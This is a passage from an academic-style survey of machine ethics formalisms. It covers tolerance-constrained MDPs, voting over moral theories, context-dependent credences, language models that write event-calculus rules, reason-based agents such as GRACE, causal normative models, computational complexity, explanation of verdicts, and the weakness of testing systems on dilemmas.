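where `V^π` is the value of policy `π` for the task. Svegliato and colleagues give three examples of such principles. One forbids any action with a chance of leading to a forbidden state, and another permits only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state. The third is based on W. D. Ross's *prima facie duties*, which can conflict with and outweigh one another. It allows the agent to neglect duties up to a limit:

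`Σ d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ`

`J^π(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s') [ Σ φ(δ, s') + J^π(s') ]`

Here `d(s)` is the probability of starting in state `s`, `φ(δ, s')` is the penalty for neglecting duty `δ` in state `s'`, and `τ` is the tolerance. `J^π(s)` is the total penalty the agent can expect from state `s` onwards.

In the trolley MDP with a switch that jams one time in ten, suppose the only duty is to protect life and each death has a penalty of 1. Throwing the switch has an expected penalty of 1.4, compared with 5 for waiting. The table shows how the tolerance affects which policies the agent can choose.

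| Tolerance | Policies that satisfy the principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Always throwing the switch, or throwing it at least five times in six |
| 5 | Any policy |

The agent has no reason to do better than the tolerance requires. If waiting were slightly better for its task, an agent with a tolerance of 5 would always let the five people die, and one with a tolerance of 2 would do so deliberately one time in six. Svegliato and colleagues' simulated car similarly used its tolerance by sometimes speeding on the first road of its route.

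When no policy satisfies the moral principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system *unrealizable*. They advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications and perhaps change the model or the ethical settings. This is sensible advice at the design stage, but it doesn't help a machine that first encounters such a case in use. The rule about forbidden states is especially likely to leave no permissible policy. If the deaths of the five are a forbidden state, the bystander may neither wait nor throw a switch that could jam. Hansson objects to such rules because almost any action has some chance of violating one. Hypothetical retrospection always produces a recommendation because it selects the least objectionable option.

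Svegliato and colleagues also measure the *price of morality*, the task value lost by following a moral principle. On three simulated journeys, forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit reduced the value by 15% to 20%. Under the duties principle, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced the loss from 16–24% to 7–19%. Imitating an exemplar who also avoided highways and crowded places reduced the value by 94% on one journey.

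Seven planning and robotics experts then tried to make the car obey a set of moral requirements in two ways. When they wrote the requirements as duties with a tolerance, every policy met them and was the best available for the task. When they changed the rewards instead, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for the duties. The sample is small, but the result fits the Burning Room, where a small change to one reward changed the best policy.

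Nashed and colleagues extend the method to principles that explicitly consider other people. One is based on John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which asks people to choose without knowing their own position. When a car merges into another lane, its policy must have about the same value for the car as the situation has for any other driver whose circumstances differ only in the facts the veil hides.

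### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman give each moral theory a *credence*, which is the probability that it is correct. An agent could then maximise a weighted sum of the theories' rewards:

`R(s, a, s') = Σ C_i W_i(s, a, s')`

`C_i` is the credence in theory `i` and `W_i` is how good the step is according to that theory. This is called *maximising expected choice-worthiness*. It works only if the theories share a scale, since measuring one theory's rewards in units a million times smaller would make it a million times more influential. Nobody knows how many units of welfare equal one broken promise, so Ecoffet and Lehman propose voting systems in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units.

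In *Nash voting*, a separate learning agent represents each moral theory and spends a fixed budget of votes. In tests on the trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each agent spent its whole budget on the option its theory ranked highest. This voting pattern also prevented compromise in the grid world with the large man, where Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, though both theories ranked that option second.

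*Variance voting* removes these faults by calculating the votes directly. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

`Σ C_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i`

where `Q_i(s, a)` is the expected total reward under theory `i`, `μ_i(s)` is its average over the available actions, and `σ_i` measures how much the rewards typically vary between actions. The division by `σ_i` removes the units.

But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. In one test, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. If there are five people on the main track and the agent never faces any other situation, it throws the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to about 0.89. The difference between one death and five is small compared with −300, so utilitarianism has less influence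 on whether the agent throws the switch.

Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. If a voting system involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, it must give one voter all the power. Variance voting respects unanimity. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options and sometimes violates unanimity.

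Credences can also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should rely less on utilitarianism when it cannot predict consequences well. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need later. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so one of their methods lowers its credence in utilitarianism to 0.2 when the robot assesses saving the insulin. The credence stays at 0.6 for saving the patient, whose fate is easier to predict.

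| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Total with original credences | Total with adjusted credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Save the patient | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The robot would have saved the patient even without the adjustment. The adjustment would change the decision if the deontological score were 1 instead of 3. The totals for saving the patient would then be 0.4, so the original credences would favour the insulin and the adjusted credences would favour saving the patient.

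Using different credences in moral theories for different actions can lead an agent to choose an option that scores lower than another under every theory. Suppose options A and B score 10 and 11 under utilitarianism, and 1 and 2 under deontology. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the rest goes to deontology, A's weighted total is 9.1 and B's is 2.9. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can have this result. They see it as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't necessarily consider it a fault. But it is hard to see how a machine could justify choosing A to someone affected by the choice. The method lowers B's score because utilitarianism is unreliable for judging B, although B scores higher under both theories.

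### Does expected utility hide risk?

Critics often object that expected utility loses morally important information about risk. Kolker and colleagues note that a utility function may treat ten injuries as equal to one death. On that scale, a certain injury is also equal to a one-in-ten chance of death, whoever bears the risk and whether or not they agreed to it. Hansson has a related worry about reducing everything to one number. A holiday in Hawaii is clearly better than an apple, but there may be no number of apples worth exactly as much as the holiday.

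Defenders of expected utility can reply that the modeller has described the consequences too coarsely. Exposing someone to danger without their consent is part of what happened, even if they escape unharmed, so the model can include it and give it a negative utility. Hansson also counts agency, virtue and intentions among the consequences.

The reply shows that expected utility can account for concerns about consent and the distribution of risk. But someone must notice each concern in advance and decide how much it matters compared with a death, and the theory doesn't help with either task. A modeller who can add any consequence and assign it any utility can also make the calculation support almost any choice.

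Hypothetical retrospection does not avoid the objection by itself. If utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, the second attack question leaves every action open to attack except the one with the highest expected utility. Apart from ties, the 2023 program then makes the same choice as expected utility maximization.

The program differs only when the modeller adds another theory or divides utilities into *classes*, where anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. Kolker and colleagues apply these classes to a library system that could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student before a test. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 5% chance that the others will find out. If discovery is five times as bad as passing is good, recommending the book has an expected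 utility of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.3 for not recommending it, so the system decides against it. If discovery belongs to a higher class, the modeller doesn't have to specify exactly how bad it is relative to passing, but the system would decide against the recommendation even if the chance of discovery were one in a million.

A Multi-Moral MDP could preserve more information about who faces which risks by using a more detailed kind of worth, but Kolker and colleagues warn that the computation could then grow exponentially.

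## How are the models built and run, and what have tests shown?

Someone has to build a model of a case before any of these programs can judge it. In the event calculus and in HERA, a person writes nearly all of the model. More of a POMDP can come from data, because a program can estimate the transition probabilities by counting what follows each action.

| Formalism | What a person usually writes | What a program can learn from data |
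|---|---|---|
| Event calculus | Preconditions, effects, priorities and values | Missing rules, from examples with known answers |
| Causal agency models | Equations, intentions and utilities | Which of several listed sets of utilities people seem to hold |
| POMDPs | States, actions, observations and rewards | Transition probabilities, and which of the listed reward functions is correct |

Hand-written models can be fragile. Nallur describes a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's laws, assigning a negative utility to violating each law. A typing mistake could have reversed the robot's priorities without causing an error message.

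### Language models as modellers

Researchers have begun using language models to write some of these rules. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, tested this on a version of the event calculus designed for monitoring event streams. They gave each model the vocabulary of the calculus, some worked examples, a list of the possible events and an English description of each rule. The model then wrote the formal rules without corrections.

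The applications included online sales, committee votes and formal debates. Their rules specify what each participant may or must do and when a penalty applies, so they resemble moral rules in form. However, none of the applications is a moral dilemma.

To score the results, Kouvaras and colleagues ran the generated rules and hand-written rules on the same data and compared the periods during which each fluent held. The *F1 score* is 1 if the periods match exactly, and it falls if the generated rules miss some periods or add false ones. In each of the six applications with data, at least one of three language models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored 1 or close to it. These applications include the debate, whose hand-written version has 24 rules with 61 conditions.

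The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the debate, a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable *or* if nobody objects to it, but Claude sometimes wrote "and". In a hospital, the same mistake could turn "treat if the patient consents or the danger is immediate" into a rule that requires both. Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round, so old votes could carry over.

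The English descriptions were also very precise, numbering the conditions and specifying when each fact starts and stops being true. To write one for the trolley problem, a person must first decide, for example, whether the impact and the death are separate facts. A high F1 score shows that the language model translated the description faithfully, but the description may still be wrong.

Other systems use language models for smaller parts of the work. *LLM+AL* (2025) uses one to supply background knowledge that a problem leaves unstated, such as the fact that crossing a river in a boat changes the boat's location. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025), a language model turns the sentences of a story into logical facts, and a reasoning program uses them to answer questions. If an answer is wrong, a learning program looks for rules that would have given the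 right one. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a person and a language model together turn broad ethical principles into rules for a particular planning problem.

Judging causes seems to be harder than translating rules. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,093 short stories, each with a question about whether one event caused another. The correct answers come from experiments on how people judge such stories, although GPT-4o produced 930 of the stories by rewriting others. In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a machine and forgets. Kate, who works in another department, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks. The correct answer is that Kate's omission was a cause. McGrath's condition would probably rule it out as a cause, because oiling the machine was not Kate's job.

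Zhang and colleagues have a language model list the events in a story and judge several features of each, including whether it was necessary for the outcome, whether it violated a norm and whether it was intentional. A fixed algorithm then combines these judgements into an answer. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, from 63.8% to 71.8%. Four people who each answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%. The human figure is low partly because only one answer to each question counts as correct, even when people in the original experiments split almost evenly.

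The language models identified more than 90% of the events correctly, so most of the difficulty lay in judging the events' features. The method also produces no structural equations that an investigator could solve again after changing one variable, as HERA allows. Instead, the language model estimates directly whether an event was a cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying actual causes needs a more formal component. Their program succeeds only if it reproduces the influence of norms on people's answers, whereas Sarmiento and colleagues want to keep norms out of causal judgements.

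### Learning moral reasons from feedback

A system can also learn its moral rules case by case. Lisa Dargasz's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may knock people off the bridge, and people who fall into the river will drown unless it rescues them. The agent's moral knowledge consists of *default rules*, which link a fact to an obligation that a stronger obligation can override:

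- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

At first, the agent may lack the rule about rescue and continue with its delivery. A *moral judge* then tells it that it should have rescued the person and why, and the agent adds the rule. In the same way, it learns which rule has priority when two conflict. Separate components carry out the obligations. One blocks movements that could push someone off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to reach a drowning person.

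In the first experiments, the agent learned the rules and acted on them. But the moral judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that the agent can learn rules a programmer has written down. They didn't test how it would handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback from people. The rules also don't cover means and side effects. If rescue has priority, the agent may push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, which the thesis suggests is arguably justifiable.

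Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this approach to agents of almost any kind, including language models. They distinguish *primitive actions*, such as dialling a number, from *macro action types*, such as reporting a risk of self-harm. Moral reasons usually concern the types, but an agent can only perform primitive actions. GRACE therefore divides the decision between three modules:

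1. The moral module uses default rules to determine which action types are permissible.
2. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a primitive action that serves its task and belongs to a permissible type.
3. The guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not fit.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule about protecting sensitive data, which includes the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. A human overseer objects that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule to report such dangers, which takes priority over privacy. If the therapist later tries to report the danger by calling a number that does not belong to an emergency service, the guard can block the call.

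The division of labour between the modules is less clear in a harder version of the case, in which the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The rules then support both reporting the danger and respecting the patient's wish, and neither has priority. The moral module permits both, so the decision-making module, which pursues the therapist's task, makes the most serious moral choice in the example. Its reasons for that choice may be hard to inspect.

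The guard's task is also difficult because, as Jahn and colleagues acknowledge, it is not always clear whether a primitive action belongs to a permitted type, especially when its results are uncertain. The trolley problem raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide whether throwing the switch counts as killing. GRACE makes this decision a separate step that people can examine, but provides no method for making it.

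An agent with a rule about rescuing drowning people would still ignore someone staggering along the riverbank. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, proposes *causal normative models*, which add rules about reasons for action to a structural causal model so that a program can derive earlier duties from later ones. In the main example, a weak dam may burst and flood a village. The modeller supplies only the rule that danger to the villagers is a reason to rescue them. The program can derive that the dam's weakness is a reason to reinforce it if three conditions hold:

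- **Actual causation:** The weakness is an actual cause of the danger under Halpern's 2015 definition.
- **Effectiveness:** Reinforcing the dam would prevent the danger.
- **Aim at discontinuation:** The original duty, rescuing the villagers, aims to end the danger.

Without the condition about effectiveness, a weak dam could be a reason to go fishing. The condition about aims deals with rules such as "slow down if children are nearby". Slowing down is not meant to make the children leave, so a self-driving car should not infer a duty to keep children away from the road.

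Whether the program derives a duty depends on how the causal model is written. Muskalla gives two versions of the equation for the dam bursting, which amount to `burst := weak ∧ other` and `burst := weak ∨ other`, where `other` stands for unobserved factors. If those factors are present, the first version makes the weakness a cause, because the dam would have held if it had not been weak, and the program can derive a duty to reinforce it. In the second version the dam would have burst anyway, so the weakness is not a cause and no duty follows.

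The method also assumes a deterministic causal model that comes from elsewhere. Under the condition about causation, a dam's weakness is a reason to act only if the dam is actually going to burst. Engineers also reinforce dams that might burst, but Muskalla leaves such cases to future work. The paper reports no experiments.

### How the computation grows

A good model may still take too long to use. Berreby and colleagues use a tree of simulations for counterfactuals, and with n choices it can contain up to 2ⁿ histories, which is more than a million for 20 choices. The tree is often much smaller. Paul's roadside rescue involves 4 choices but has 5 histories instead of 16, because he cannot take later steps if he skips the earlier ones. When each choice is possible only after the previous action, n choices give n + 1 histories.

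The order of actions can matter more than their number. Stenseke counts the possible plans for an agent that can perform each available action at most once.

| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |

HERA's but-for test is quick because it changes only one variable. Halpern's definition also requires a search for facts to hold fixed, and with 20 other variables there are about a million possible sets of facts. Halpern proved that checking whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer can be verified quickly once the right facts to hold fixed are known, but no known method always finds them quickly. If a cause can contain several facts, the program must also check that none of them is unnecessary.

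POMDPs are harder to solve because a policy has to specify an action for every possible history of observations. The Burning Room has three actions and three possible observations. A two-step policy needs one action for the start and one for each observation, so there are 3⁴ = 81 policies. With three steps there are 13 histories and about 1.6 million policies, and with four steps there are 40 histories and about 12 quintillion policies. Good solvers do not try every policy, but the worst case remains hard. Stenseke cites proofs that solving POMDPs with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, like the hardest planning problems, and that solving them with an infinite number of steps is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

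In a Dec-POMDP, the program has to find a policy for each agent. Two agents like the robot in the Burning Room would have about 2.5 trillion pairs of three-step policies. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with a finite number of steps are complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve all of them, even with two agents. The Goofspiel experiment avoided this difficulty because the players' policies were already fixed, so the program only had to explain the result.

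A designer can reduce the computation by accepting an approximate answer. Some approximation methods have a proven limit on how far their answers can be from the best one, but that limit may be large. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. The method cannot determine whether 50 is good enough, so someone has to decide.

Approximation also weakens moral guarantees in ways that an average score can hide. A program that checks only some combinations of actions may miss the one showing that a plan caused harm, and so permit the plan even though the do-no-harm principle forbids it. A program that simulates 1,000 random futures has about a 37% chance of missing a disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each.

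Another option is to simplify the model. A program can work quickly along a single chain of causes in a *Bayesian network* (a causal graph with probabilities), but in general even approximate calculations in such networks are NP-hard. Stenseke warns that a network simple enough to solve may not describe the real causes, in which case the program solves a different problem from the real one.

### Extracting reasons from a verdict

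HERA's logical formulas let a program explain a verdict as well as reach it. Lindner and Möllney use a symmetric trolley problem, with person 1 on the main track and person 2 on the side track. The do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing anything bad, permits the bystander to refrain but not to pull the lever.

The whole formula would justify each verdict, but it quickly becomes too long for a useful explanation. The program looks for two kinds of shorter reason:

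- A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of true facts that guarantees the verdict. Logicians call such a set a *prime implicant* of the formula.
- A *necessary reason* is a smallest statement that must be true for the verdict to hold. It is based on a *prime implicate*.

| Verdict | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining is permissible | It does not cause person 1's death, and it does not cause person 2's survival; or it does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | It does not cause person 1's death; also, person 2's survival is not both bad and caused by refraining |
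| Pulling is impermissible | Person 2's death is bad, and pulling causes it | Person 2's death is bad; also, pulling causes it |

The most natural explanation is usually a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. For refraining, the only such reason is that it does not cause person 1's death. Using only this reason removes the odd remark about person 2's survival, which appears because the formula checks every possible consequence for badness.

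This kind of reason does not always exist. Suppose that pulling the lever kills two people. Either death alone is enough to make pulling impermissible, so neither is necessary. The verdict is overdetermined, like the village's loss of water, and the program has to use one of the other kinds of reason.

The search can also be slow because a formula may have exponentially many prime implicants. Explaining the verdict on refraining takes very little time under the do-no-harm principle but several minutes under double effect, even in this tiny example.

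The explanations are faithful to the model, so they repeat its assumptions. The program reports that refraining did not cause person 1's death only because HERA's equations leave refraining out. A listener who thinks that the bystander let someone die, and was therefore a cause of the death, would learn the program's assumption but get no argument for it. Lindner and Möllney also mention that someone who doesn't know the principle may wonder why causing a death matters, and that a person visiting a friend in hospital should not explain the visit by saying that it causes no harm.

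Lindner and Möllney began a user study on which reasons people find most helpful. In a later study, Krarup and colleagues let people suggest changes to a robot's plan and gave them automatic explanations that compared the original plan with the changed one. The explanations helped people understand the robot's ethical principles. This understanding is useful for oversight, but people who understand a principle may still disagree with it or fail to notice that the causal model is wrong.

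### What passing a dilemma proves

Most of the ten machine ethics systems that Nallur compared had received little testing by 2020. He marks five as tested in simulation and three in user studies. Two systems, HERA and a healthcare robot, had both kinds of test, and four had neither. Berreby and colleagues' event calculus and Abel and colleagues' POMDPs were tested only in simulation. Nallur marks just one system, Armstrong's untested proposal, as able to keep learning.

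The tests came from a few dilemmas: the trolley problem, the Burning Room, Cake or Death and the lying robot. Nallur traces each of them, except the trolley problem, to a paper that also proposed a way for machines to handle it. He defends dilemmas as the only benchmark engineers have, since ethicists have not proposed a better one. Stenseke also reports that machine ethics has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether a result would carry over to other situations.

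In 2017, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues published preliminary results on human judgement that link how difficult people find a dilemma to its causal structure. Such results can help justify what a model includes, but they cannot show that its verdicts are morally right, since people may find a case difficult and still judge it badly.

Even a dilemma that the modeller wrote can expose mistakes. For example, recalculating the Burning Room shows that the printed rewards do not support the published policy. A dilemma can also show that a formalism can make a distinction, as the two trolley cases do for the event calculus.

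Passing a test is much weaker evidence of how a system will handle new cases if the same person wrote the dilemma, the model and the expected answer. HERA's verdict on pushing the onlooker, for example, depends on which of two equations the modeller writes. A modeller who knows the textbook answer can adjust the equations until the program gives it, perhaps without realising it. This builds the answer into the model, as labelling a killing "intentional" does, but less visibly.

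In a stronger test, one group would describe cases in ordinary language, and several other people would encode each case without knowing the expected verdict. Researchers could then measure how often the verdict changed with the encoding. If it changed often, the program's answers would depend more on the modeller than on the moral principle. Rare changes would show that the method was reliable, although philosophers would still disagree about many of the verdicts.

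Jahn and colleagues plan to test GRACE with real human overseers instead of simulated ones. They also intend to measure how reliably the agent follows its moral rules in new situations and how much worse it performs its task as a result.
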